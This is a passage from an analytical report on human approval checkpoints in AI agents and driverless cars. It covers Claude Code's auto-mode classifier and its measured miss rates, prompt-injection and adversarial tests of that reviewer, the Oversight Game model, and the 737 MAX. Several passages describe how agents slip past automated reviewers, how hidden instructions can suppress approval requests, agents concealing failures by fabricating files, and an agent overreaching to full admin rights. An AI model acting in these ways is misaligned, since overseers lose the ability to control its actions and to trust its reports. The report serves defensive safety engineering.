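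A user can lift many of these blocks by typing an approval that names both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too vague because a force push overwrites shared code and the user hasn't said which branch. An approval normally covers one action. Users can also type prohibitions, such as "don't push", but the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the prohibition stops working if Claude Code shortens the conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must hold.

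Some actions are meant to stay blocked whatever the user says. According to Anthropic's August post, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier may not catch every attempt. In the earlier tests, before Anthropic announced this rule, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

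By default, a request to delete a critical directory, such as a user's whole home directory, skips Claude Code's classifier. In a terminal, Claude Code instead asks the user and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. A careless user can still approve it. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands, so it doesn't replace restrictions enforced by the operating system.

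After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary prompts return. Approving the prompted action starts auto mode again. If nobody is there to answer, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work. (An earlier version ended the run.)

These limits matter because an agent can try again. If the classifier missed each dangerous attempt independently 17% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be

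1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

A miss rate for single actions can understate the risk from an agent that keeps pursuing the same goal. The agent's attempts are not independent, though, and when an action is blocked, Claude Code instructs the agent to look for a safer path instead of working around the block.

### Tests of the reviewer

The 52 dangerous actions from employees' sessions are more realistic than the commands in the tester study, but the sample is small. If it were random, a miss rate of 17% would be compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history. People make this mistake too, but a person can ask the user what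 they meant.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built the attacks to defeat the classifier, so neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary work.

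Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Claude Code scans such material separately and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. The test could show little benefit from the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average without it.

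The same test is more informative about Codex, OpenAI's competing coding agent, which also has an automatic review mode. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time in that mode and 19.03% of the time with full access, so automatic review cut successful attacks to less than a third. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, which left out both companies' browser safeguards. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

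Anthropic also lists actions that the reviewer stopped inside the company. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. These cases help show what an agent might do, but they include only the reviewer's successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published data cover only Claude Code. Programmers usually have version control, so many of their agents' mistakes are easy to reverse. An agent that sends messages or edits records in another company's service may have no such protection, and the miss rates measured on code may not apply to it.

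Anthropic advises that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. The shop could follow this advice by setting a rule that forces a prompt before the agent deletes anything in production, even in auto mode, so it wouldn't have to rely on an employee remembering to switch modes.

### Rules at other companies

OpenAI's system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in 2025, describes three levels of control. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. The user has to watch it work on sensitive sites, such as email. The agent refuses some high-risk tasks. A user who is only watching would react too late to stop a deletion that finishes in a second.

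Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets developers add a plain confirmation before an action runs, or return control to a person or program that can change the details first. For the shop, the second option would let an employee correct the list of customers instead of accepting or rejecting the whole deletion.

### Who triggers the request

An approval can protect people only if something triggers the request. An agent that decides when to ask must first recognise the danger, but the mistake that makes an action dangerous may also prevent the request. For example, an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy has no reason to ask before emptying it. An attacker's hidden instructions could also tell an agent not to ask. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

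The agent then has to describe the action truthfully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files or replacing sources they couldn't reach. They also cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. They suggest comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of its commands. For an approval, that comparison has to happen before the action runs.

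A rule can trigger the request instead. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around a model that runs its tools and enforces limits a *harness*. A harness can require approval for every live deletion, even if the agent has noticed no danger. Such rules often match the wording of a command, so they can miss other commands with the same effect. For example, Claude Code's check on critical directories covers two common deletion commands, but other commands can delete the same directories.

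The automated reviewer avoids some of this by judging what a command would do. For example, if an agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the script's contents. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the reviewer checks the instructions, because the second agent would treat them as a request from the user. Unlike a rule or a database permission, however, the reviewer has to recognise the danger.

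The shop could ensure that its agent requests approval by not giving it a password for live deletions. A separate program would issue one only after an employee had approved the list of customers. The agent should still ask other questions, such as whether a suspended account counts as closed, because no rule can cover every ambiguity. But a safety case should not rely on those questions unless tests show that the agent reliably asks them when needed.

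### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies requests that the agent triggers. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action. A control layer then chooses to *play*, which runs the action, or to *ask*. The human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee* at the same moment, without knowing the control layer's choice.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
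| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The human can replace the action or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can intervene only if the agent asks. They chose this restriction to represent settings in which forcing an intervention is impossible or impractical. Human oversight in the model therefore depends on the agent's incentive to ask.

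Their main result requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, each player's expected long-run reward has two parts:

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

The agent and the human share Φ, and a policy is a rule for choosing between the two options in every situation. Suppose the agent switches from ask to play in one situation and is no worse off. The human's policy hasn't changed, so the agent's second term is the same and Φ can't have fallen. Overman and Bayati also assume that the human's second term doesn't fall when the agent asks less, which they call the *ask-burden assumption*. Under this assumption, neither part of the human's value falls, so an increase in autonomy that benefits the agent can't make the human worse off.

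The ask-burden assumption excludes people who benefit from being asked, who may be common. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers lose skill and awareness when automation leaves them little to do. If so, answering an agent's questions now may help a person catch mistakes later, and an agent that stops asking removes that benefit.

A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and a small penalty for each request and each act of oversight. Overman and Bayati also prove that, with shared rewards, if some pair of policies never allows an unsafe action, then the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, because neither player alone can reduce the small penalties without giving up safety.

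In one of their experiments, an unsafe action costs 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Consider a single step in which oversight always prevents the harm. If *p* is the probability that the proposed action is unsafe, asking is worthwhile when

50*p* > 0.2,

or when *p* exceeds 0.4%. Now suppose the person catches only 13.6% of unsafe actions, as the testers did. The threshold rises to about 2.9%. The agent should then ask less often and take more risks alone, because the person is worse at the job. The arithmetic makes sense for costs, but a designer who wants a safe system should respond by adding a different safeguard.

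If the rewards are only nearly the same, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose each player's reward at every step can differ from a shared one by at most *κ*. The human's loss from an agent that stops asking is then at most

4*κ* ÷ (1 − *γ*),

where *γ* is the weight given to the next step compared with the present one. With *γ* = 0.99, the value in the same experiment, and *κ* = 0.1, the bound is 40, almost as bad as one unsafe action.

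That experiment used a small grid in which lava appeared only after the agent had learned its route. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the route, and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Training reduced the share of unsafe outcomes from about 15% to zero, and by the end the agent was asking and the human overseeing about 28% of the time.

A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email, payments and smart locks. Overman and Bayati trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human. In the 30 scenarios held back for testing, the agent asked in 99.4% of the risky situations and 3.9% of the safe ones. But the simulated human didn't get tired, and it had trained on the same reward as the agent. The training penalties also reflected risks the researchers had already identified. If a company leaves the live database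 off its list of dangers, it can't expect its agent to learn to ask about it.

### Replace approvals, redesign them or fix the checkpoints

Anthropic's approach replaces most routine approvals with automated review. Its tests give it the best numerical support of the three approaches, and fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, even after 50 commands. But most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and a flaw in one classifier can affect all its users at once. Automated review also can't supply an owner's consent. The classifier can only look for evidence of consent, and errors in this step were the most common cause of the misses that Anthropic examined.

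Mitchell and colleagues want designers to redesign approvals to fit what people can attend to. An agent would ask only about decisions that need human judgment, and software would check the rest. The agent would finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together. This would suit the trial copy in the shop example, but the review would come too late for a live deletion. They also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, scheduling breaks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure.

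They argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as the work goes on. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, since explanations can be wrong and can themselves encourage people to agree. Finally, they worry that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, an agent may learn to produce summaries that tired people accept.

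These concerns are reasonable, and much of the research behind them comes from older forms of automation. But Mitchell and colleagues don't report how many dangerous actions people would catch with the redesigned approvals, so a safety case can't yet treat those approvals as more effective than ordinary ones.

Others would keep human checkpoints at fixed places and scale them to the risk. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and actions that exceed limits users have set. Fixed checkpoints make it easy for an inspector to confirm that an agent never deletes live data without requesting approval, but the inspector can't tell from this whether anyone reads the requests. Supporters often add that a company could relax the checkpoints as an agent proves reliable, but a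 good record on small edits is weak evidence that the agent will correctly perform a deletion it does once a year.

The three approaches can work together because they suit different actions. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates in Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. A person who checked only the blocked actions would find that about one in six was dangerous, so each would deserve attention. That person would never see the two dangerous actions the reviewer allowed, so the shop still needs isolation and tested backups.

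The shop's last step, destroying the backups, should have a set checkpoint, and the prompt should be as informative as possible. It could show the number of customers, any who had paid recently, and whether the erased records match the approved list. Those facts should come from the database or a separate program, so that an agent that is wrong about the data can't pass its mistake on to the owner.

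## How a classification is tested before deployment

The shop whose agent deletes customer records predicts that no mistake on a trial copy can reach the live data, so it lets the agent work there without approval. It also predicts that the owner will notice any errors when she checks the list before the old backups disappear. Testers can examine both predictions before the agent starts work, but with different tests. For the first, they remove or falsify the human action and see whether anything bad follows. For the second, they measure how well people perform the check. Neither test can replace the other, because testers who know that a vehicle's remote helpers answer 99% of questions correctly still don't know what the vehicle does after a wrong answer.

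### Withholding, delaying and falsifying human input

The table gives invented tests of the claim that a human action is not safety-critical.

| What the testers do | Driverless taxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the reply | Ignore a question from a car near a railway crossing | Leave a deletion prompt unanswered overnight |
| Delay the reply | Send "the road is clear" after a cyclist has arrived | Approve the deletion of an empty folder after another program has put a backup in it |
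| Give a wrong reply | Say that a loading school bus has no active signals | Say that the live server is the test server |
| Intervene unprompted | Send a new path while the car is turning | Press stop halfway through a change to a database |
| Create many requests at once | Switch off every traffic light in a simulated district | Start 50 agents that all need the same person |

Tests of delayed replies reveal the most near a deadline. The car that can't distinguish a wall from steam has about four seconds before it must brake, so testers should send replies just before and just after that deadline. Claude Code won't delete a critical directory if nobody answers within two minutes, so an approval that arrives after 121 seconds should have no effect. Testers should also check that the system doesn't treat a late reply as an answer to its next question.

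If testers generate wrong replies at random, most will be absurd, such as a path through a building, and the software will easily reject them. It is better to pick the most harmful answer a real person could plausibly give to each question. Testers should degrade the system's own sensors at the same time, because rain that blurs a helper's picture may also blur the car's view. Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to look for such shared causes of failure throughout development.

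The tests also need a strict definition of failure. In Austin, the taxi passed the bus without hitting anyone, so a test that counted only collisions would have recorded a success. Testers learn more by counting every departure from the set of safe states, including a stop that blocks a fire engine. They can send the taxi false answers in simulation or on a closed course, with a child-sized dummy beside the bus, but they should not do so in public traffic.

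A test of heavy demand has to send requests faster than the staff can handle them, and last long enough for a backlog to build up. It will then show whether all the waiting cars are somewhere safe, and whether hurried workers give worse answers.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is

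*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

To claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials in total. If they fix the fault, they can count the earlier successes only if they can argue that the fix changed nothing else, because those trials tested a different system.

The number of trials required depends heavily on how the answers are classified. In case B, a vehicle asks a remote worker 1,000 questions a year, and people will tolerate 0.01 accidents a year. To call the answers "not safety-critical", the designer assumes that every answer is wrong, so the vehicle may act on only one wrong answer in 100,000. Showing this takes about 300,000 clean trials. If the safety case instead relies on the worker being wrong at most 1% of the time, the vehicle may act on one wrong answer in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000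 clean trials of the vehicle and 300 of the worker.

Relying on a person therefore appears to take about 90 times less testing to justify. The real saving is smaller, because realistic trials of people are much harder to arrange than simulated trials of a vehicle. The calculation also depends on the vehicle's checks working as well on the questions that people get wrong, which may be the hardest ones, as on the others.

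A computer can run 300,000 simulations, but testers have to vary the scenes as real ones vary, because repeating one scene tests only that scene. Even then, the results are only as reliable as the simulator. Some designs need far fewer trials because engineers can inspect what makes them safe. For example, if a database account has no permission to erase records, a few attempted deletions can confirm that the setting works.

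Trials with people are rarely independent, since one confused helper may make the same mistake repeatedly. A rough correction is

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. If 30 helpers each answer 100 questions correctly and *ρ* is 0.05, the 3,000 answers are worth about 500. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.6%, not 0.1%.

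### Measuring the people a safety case relies on

Test participants should resemble the eventual users or staff in experience and training, and should have the same screen, time pressure and competing tasks. Engineers who built the system make poor test subjects because they know its weak points. If staff will work night shifts, some trials should take place at the end of one.

The danger should also be as rare as it will be in use, or nearly so, because of the rare-target effect, and participants should not know it is coming. Participants who notice a planted danger are likely to watch for the next one, so each person provides roughly one good trial.

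Demonstrating high human reliability therefore requires a very large study. To support a failure probability of 0.1, a company needs 29 people who all catch the danger, or 46 if one of them misses it. To support 0.001, it needs about 3,000 people without a single miss. At 200 prompts each, that is 600,000 prompts in total. Few companies will run such a study, which is another reason to follow the plant engineers and assume a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for an ordinary alarm response.

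Anthropic's experiment had roughly the right design, because each tester encountered one dangerous command without warning. The sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16% for the catch rate. Adding another thousand testers of the same kind would not resolve the other doubts about the result.

Established trials use far fewer people. An annex to ISO 26262, the car safety standard, treats 20 valid, successful trials of a scenario as reasonable evidence that drivers can normally control a fault (class C2). For tests of critical tasks on medical devices, the FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The next table shows what can be concluded from a test with no failures at these and larger sample sizes.

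| Participants, all successful | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Class C2 starts at 90%, so 20 successful drivers aren't quite enough to establish it statistically. Engineers also need other evidence, such as experience with similar faults. C1 requires 99%, which would take 299 successful drivers in each scenario.

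Medical device tests mainly look for flaws in the design. Testers watch people use the device and ask what confused them, so a single mistake can be informative. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in 10, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects one in 100. A company can reasonably use such a test to improve a pump's screen, but 15 sessions without a dosing error don't show that nurses almost never enter the wrong dose.

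### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. A new automatic function on the aircraft, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high.

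Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. The rating determined how strict the design requirements were, and it depended on what pilots would do. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's assumptions included these four:

- Pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, without a special procedure.
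- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. The guidance also suggested a figure for "immediately". The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of regulators from several countries, explains that test pilots often allow one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction for test flights into a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it

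4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to overcome. The panel found no studies that supported the four seconds. A NASA study had found much longer times among airline pilots, even for events they expected. The three-second figure goes back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the stabiliser and not the faulty sensor that might cause it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and feel the force on the controls. In the accidents, the sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore had an easier problem than the airline crews. They could also prepare for it, whereas the airline crews were not expecting a fault.

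The crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed countered more than 20 automatic stabiliser movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the flight data suggest that the crew later restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They cut the power, restored it, saw the problem return, cut it again and landed. Three flights are too few to give a rate, but they fit the NRC's distinction between feasible and reliable actions.

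Boeing had earlier evidence against its assumption. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the majority's staff, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. Six internal reports mentioned the result, according to CBS News, and Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong. One pilot's result can't establish how often pilots respond slowly, but even if Boeing had tested 10 pilots and only this one had been slow, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of slow responses would have been 39%.

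Accounts differ on whether Boeing repeated its assessment after it made MCAS more powerful. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says Boeing failed to repeat it. The NTSB says that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after a change in March 2016, and that Boeing kept the rating. Repeating the test would not have helped much if it still left out the other alarms.

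Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid finding that pilots needed practice. The House Transportation Committee reports that in 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new 737s interchangeably. The committee also found that Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. A company in that position should not be the only judge of whether its tests of pilots are realistic.

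In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two asked it to require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alarm that could accompany a fault when they assume pilots will respond quickly, and to change designs, procedures or training where needed. Another asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. Two more asked it to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots and to write them into its rules. The last two asked it to set standards for systems that tell pilots what to do first when several alarms sound, and to require their installation.

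Later proposals deal with who takes part in the tests. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the manufacturers' association GAMA, recommends measuring response times with representative pilots, allowing for surprise, and checking assumptions more thoroughly when the task is more critical or the design is newer. It also quotes a US law that requires realistic, evidence-based response times before new airliners can be certified, but only after the FAA has issued the related regulations. The FAA now includes pilots with varying experience, from US and foreign airlines, when it evaluates the training for a new airliner, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*.

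### Recording assumptions in a safety case

An assumption about people, such as "the pilot responds within four seconds", is easy to miss if it appears only as a number in a calculation. In the safety case patterns from Hawkins and colleagues, engineers link each claim to its context and evidence, and mark the points where confidence needs a separate argument. They should mark assumptions about people in the same way.

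Each assumption also needs an owner who has to justify it. Ryan and colleagues propose recording which person or organisation is responsible for each decision, action or omission. They consider ordinary project charts too coarse for this because they assign broad tasks, such as preparing the safety case. An AI system can contribute to an outcome but can't answer for it, so it can't be the owner.

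The table shows how a record might look, with the 737 MAX column filled in from hindsight and the taxi column invented.

| Entry | 737 MAX | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Pilots respond to unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds | Helpers wrongly report a school bus's signals as off at most 1% of the time |
| What depends on it | The "major" rating | The claim that the taxi rarely passes a loading bus |
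| Supporting evidence | Test-flight guidance and simulator trials without the other alarms | 299 helpers, each with one unannounced trial and no wrong answer |
| Contrary evidence | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds | Four helpers hesitated when sunlight hid the signals |
| Owner | A manager with authority to change MCAS | The head of remote operations |
| What would reopen it | A stronger MCAS or additional alarms | A new camera, screen or wording of the question |

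The row for contrary evidence is important because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which sets out Waymo's method, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the concern that safety cases tend to include only favourable findings, and hope that publishing the method will help. But the FAA knew Boeing's method and still lacked the result from 2012.

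The people who operate a system also need the record. An advisory committee recommended that manufacturers share the assumptions behind their safety assessments with airlines and use the airlines' feedback to check those assumptions (FAA, 2022). An airline that knows the manufacturer assumed crews take four seconds can report that its own crews take 10.

### What TÜV SÜD audited at Waymo

Waymo's safety case covers remote assistance, which Favarò and colleagues count among the support functions of its taxi service. Waymo has announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited both the remote assistance programme and the way Waymo manages its safety case.

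To audit Waymo's remote assistance, TÜV SÜD reviewed how helpers are trained and how Waymo carries out its procedures, and watched operations on site for several days. It confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices follow an industry best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. To audit the safety case, the auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and checked that Waymo applied its policies consistently. They compared the process with another of the consortium's best practices and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases.

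Watching helpers at work is better than only reading their manual, and an audit like this could find untrained staff or missing instructions. But the announcement doesn't include how often helpers answered wrongly, or any test in which a helper gave a car false information. As described, the audit examined procedures and how staff followed them, but did not test whether the cars stay safe when a helper is wrong. Waymo also writes that its software "does not rely solely on" what helpers tell it, which leaves open how much it relies on them.

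TÜV SÜD went further when it assessed Waymo's programme for police and fire crews. According to Waymo (2024), it took part in closed-course tests of the cars, including whether they recognised an officer's instructions and could handle an active accident scene. A similar test of remote assistance would need a school bus with its lights flashing, a dummy at the kerb, and a remote assistant who answers "No".

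## How a classification is kept correct in operation

A closed-course test can show that a driverless taxi handles a false "No" safely, but only with one version of its software and on a known kind of street. The company will later change the software, the streets and the number of cars each helper looks after. Any of these changes can make a human action safety-critical, even if the designers were originally right to classify it as harmless.

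### How a correct label becomes wrong

A classification can become wrong when the system gains new abilities. If the shop's agent can only hide customer records, a mistaken list is easy to correct. Once an engineer also lets it send email, the agent can use the same list to send messages that nobody can take back. A new location can have the same effect. Stopping to wait for an answer may be safe for a car on quiet streets until its company expands to a city where some streets cross a railway.

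One person may also have to supervise more systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it *oversight saturation* when agents produce more than people can review. This can begin long before anything visibly fails.

A company that reviews its classifications only when it installs a new model would miss changes that happen between releases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition were partly responsible.

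### How users loosen permissions

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. If both figures are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

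62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A safety case based on the programmer approving every command would be wrong for many of these users. With a change of one percentage point a week, a company that checks settings once a year would notice much too late.

Approval prompts may themselves contribute to users bypassing checks. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted automatic review because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A programmer who leaves auto mode to review a risky change herself may then see fewer prompts than she expects.

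Few people seem to revise their agents' configuration files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined these files in public code repositories and found that 58% had never been changed. Some of those may simply be new. Fewer than 1% of the files declared any limits on permissions, although the method for detecting these limits was fragile. About 10% were exact copies of files in other repositories. Copying can carry a permission that was harmless in a test project into one with live data.

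*Aletheia* (2026) offers a way to find permissions an agent doesn't need. It runs the same task with one permission removed at a time and compares what the agent can accomplish. A test based on daily work will make a permission needed only for a yearly job look unnecessary, so a person should check the results before deleting any permissions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation erodes the skills its supervisors will later need. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, usually watching the equipment and taking over when something goes wrong.

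Monitoring an automated plant and taking over from the automation are both hard. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators' skill at the controls and their knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that. The plant is also probably malfunctioning by then, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation did.

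Bainbridge also raised the concern that early automated plants depended on skills their operators had gained by running them manually, which later operators would lack. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. *Vibe Coding* (2026) raises a similar worry about software. If companies don't hire junior developers now, they may have no senior ones to check AI-written code in five to ten years.

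Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. It fits a programmer who approves the kind of code she used to write, although approving a command requires knowledge rather than manual skill. It applies less well to a remote helper who has to say whether a school bus's lights are flashing, because people don't forget what flashing lights look like.

### Evidence on loss of skill

Several experiments suggest that people learn less when AI does the work. In a controlled study cited in *Agents That Teach* (2026), developers who used AI assistance scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test, and those who delegated all the coding did worst. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students using coding agents could finish tasks without understanding the code. These results concern people failing to gain knowledge, which is different from experts losing knowledge they already had.

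In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their progress was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how often they had asked for help. This gives some support for having people attempt a task before they see the AI's answer.

The best-known evidence about experts comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons for doubt: the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and other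 measures of detection did not fall significantly.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI, and found no significant loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards.

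The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors' odds of finding a growth fell to 0.69 times what they had been (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The studies counted slightly different things, but both results are compatible with a modest loss, a ratio of about 0.8. The AI also hadn't improved these Norwegians' results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

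None of these studies measured how well people approve an agent's actions after months of doing little else. A company has good reason to plan for some loss of skill, but there is no published rate to put in a safety case, so it needs to measure the loss in its own staff. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Similarly, a programmer could write and check a database change without the agent every few weeks.

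### A register of human actions

A company can turn the record of assumptions in a safety case into a working *register* with an entry for each human action. Each entry contains the assumption, its evidence and its owner. The company adds at least one *indicator*, a number it tracks during operation, and a limit that forces a review when crossed. The owner needs the authority to restrict the system until the review is finished.

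Four indicators cover most of what can go wrong:

- requests that nobody answers;
- the time people take to respond;
- the share of answers that are wrong;
- the share of wrong answers that the system accepts.

An agent also needs an indicator of how often the approval prompt appears, since a rule or a bypass can keep it from appearing. Limits should come from the safety case, because if a company sets them from recent averages, they will drift along with the performance they are supposed to check.

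Response times need a lower limit as well as an upper one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether people take longer over complex actions, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Such signs can justify a review, but they don't measure how many errors people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers worked with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some misinterpreted evidence of a defect.

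### An update that doubles the requests

Suppose a taxi company installs a driving model that sends workers a help request sooner when its confidence is low. The company's engineers consider this a safety improvement. Requests rise from 20 to 40 per worker per hour, and each takes 75 seconds to answer. These figures are invented.

| Claim in the register | Limit | Before | After | Does the claim still hold? |
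|---|---|---|---|---|
| A waiting car stays safe until it gets an answer | Longest wait of 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes | Yes, with less to spare |
| Staff can cope if requests suddenly double | Workers busy 50% of the time | 42% | 83% | No |
| Workers rarely answer a safety question wrongly | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1% | No |
| The software refuses most wrong answers | At least 85% | 90% | Not yet tested | Unknown |
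| Cars act on few wrong answers | 80 a year | 50 | 200, if the software still refuses 90% | No |

The staff could previously handle 2.4 times the ordinary number of requests but can now handle only 1.2 times the ordinary number, so a power cut like San Francisco's would overwhelm them much sooner. A company that tracked only unanswered requests would miss this, because every request still gets an answer.

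The last row combines several changes. The cars used to ask 100,000 safety questions a year and now ask 200,000. Hurried workers also make twice as many mistakes per question, so the number of wrong answers that cars act on quadruples:

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 200 a year.

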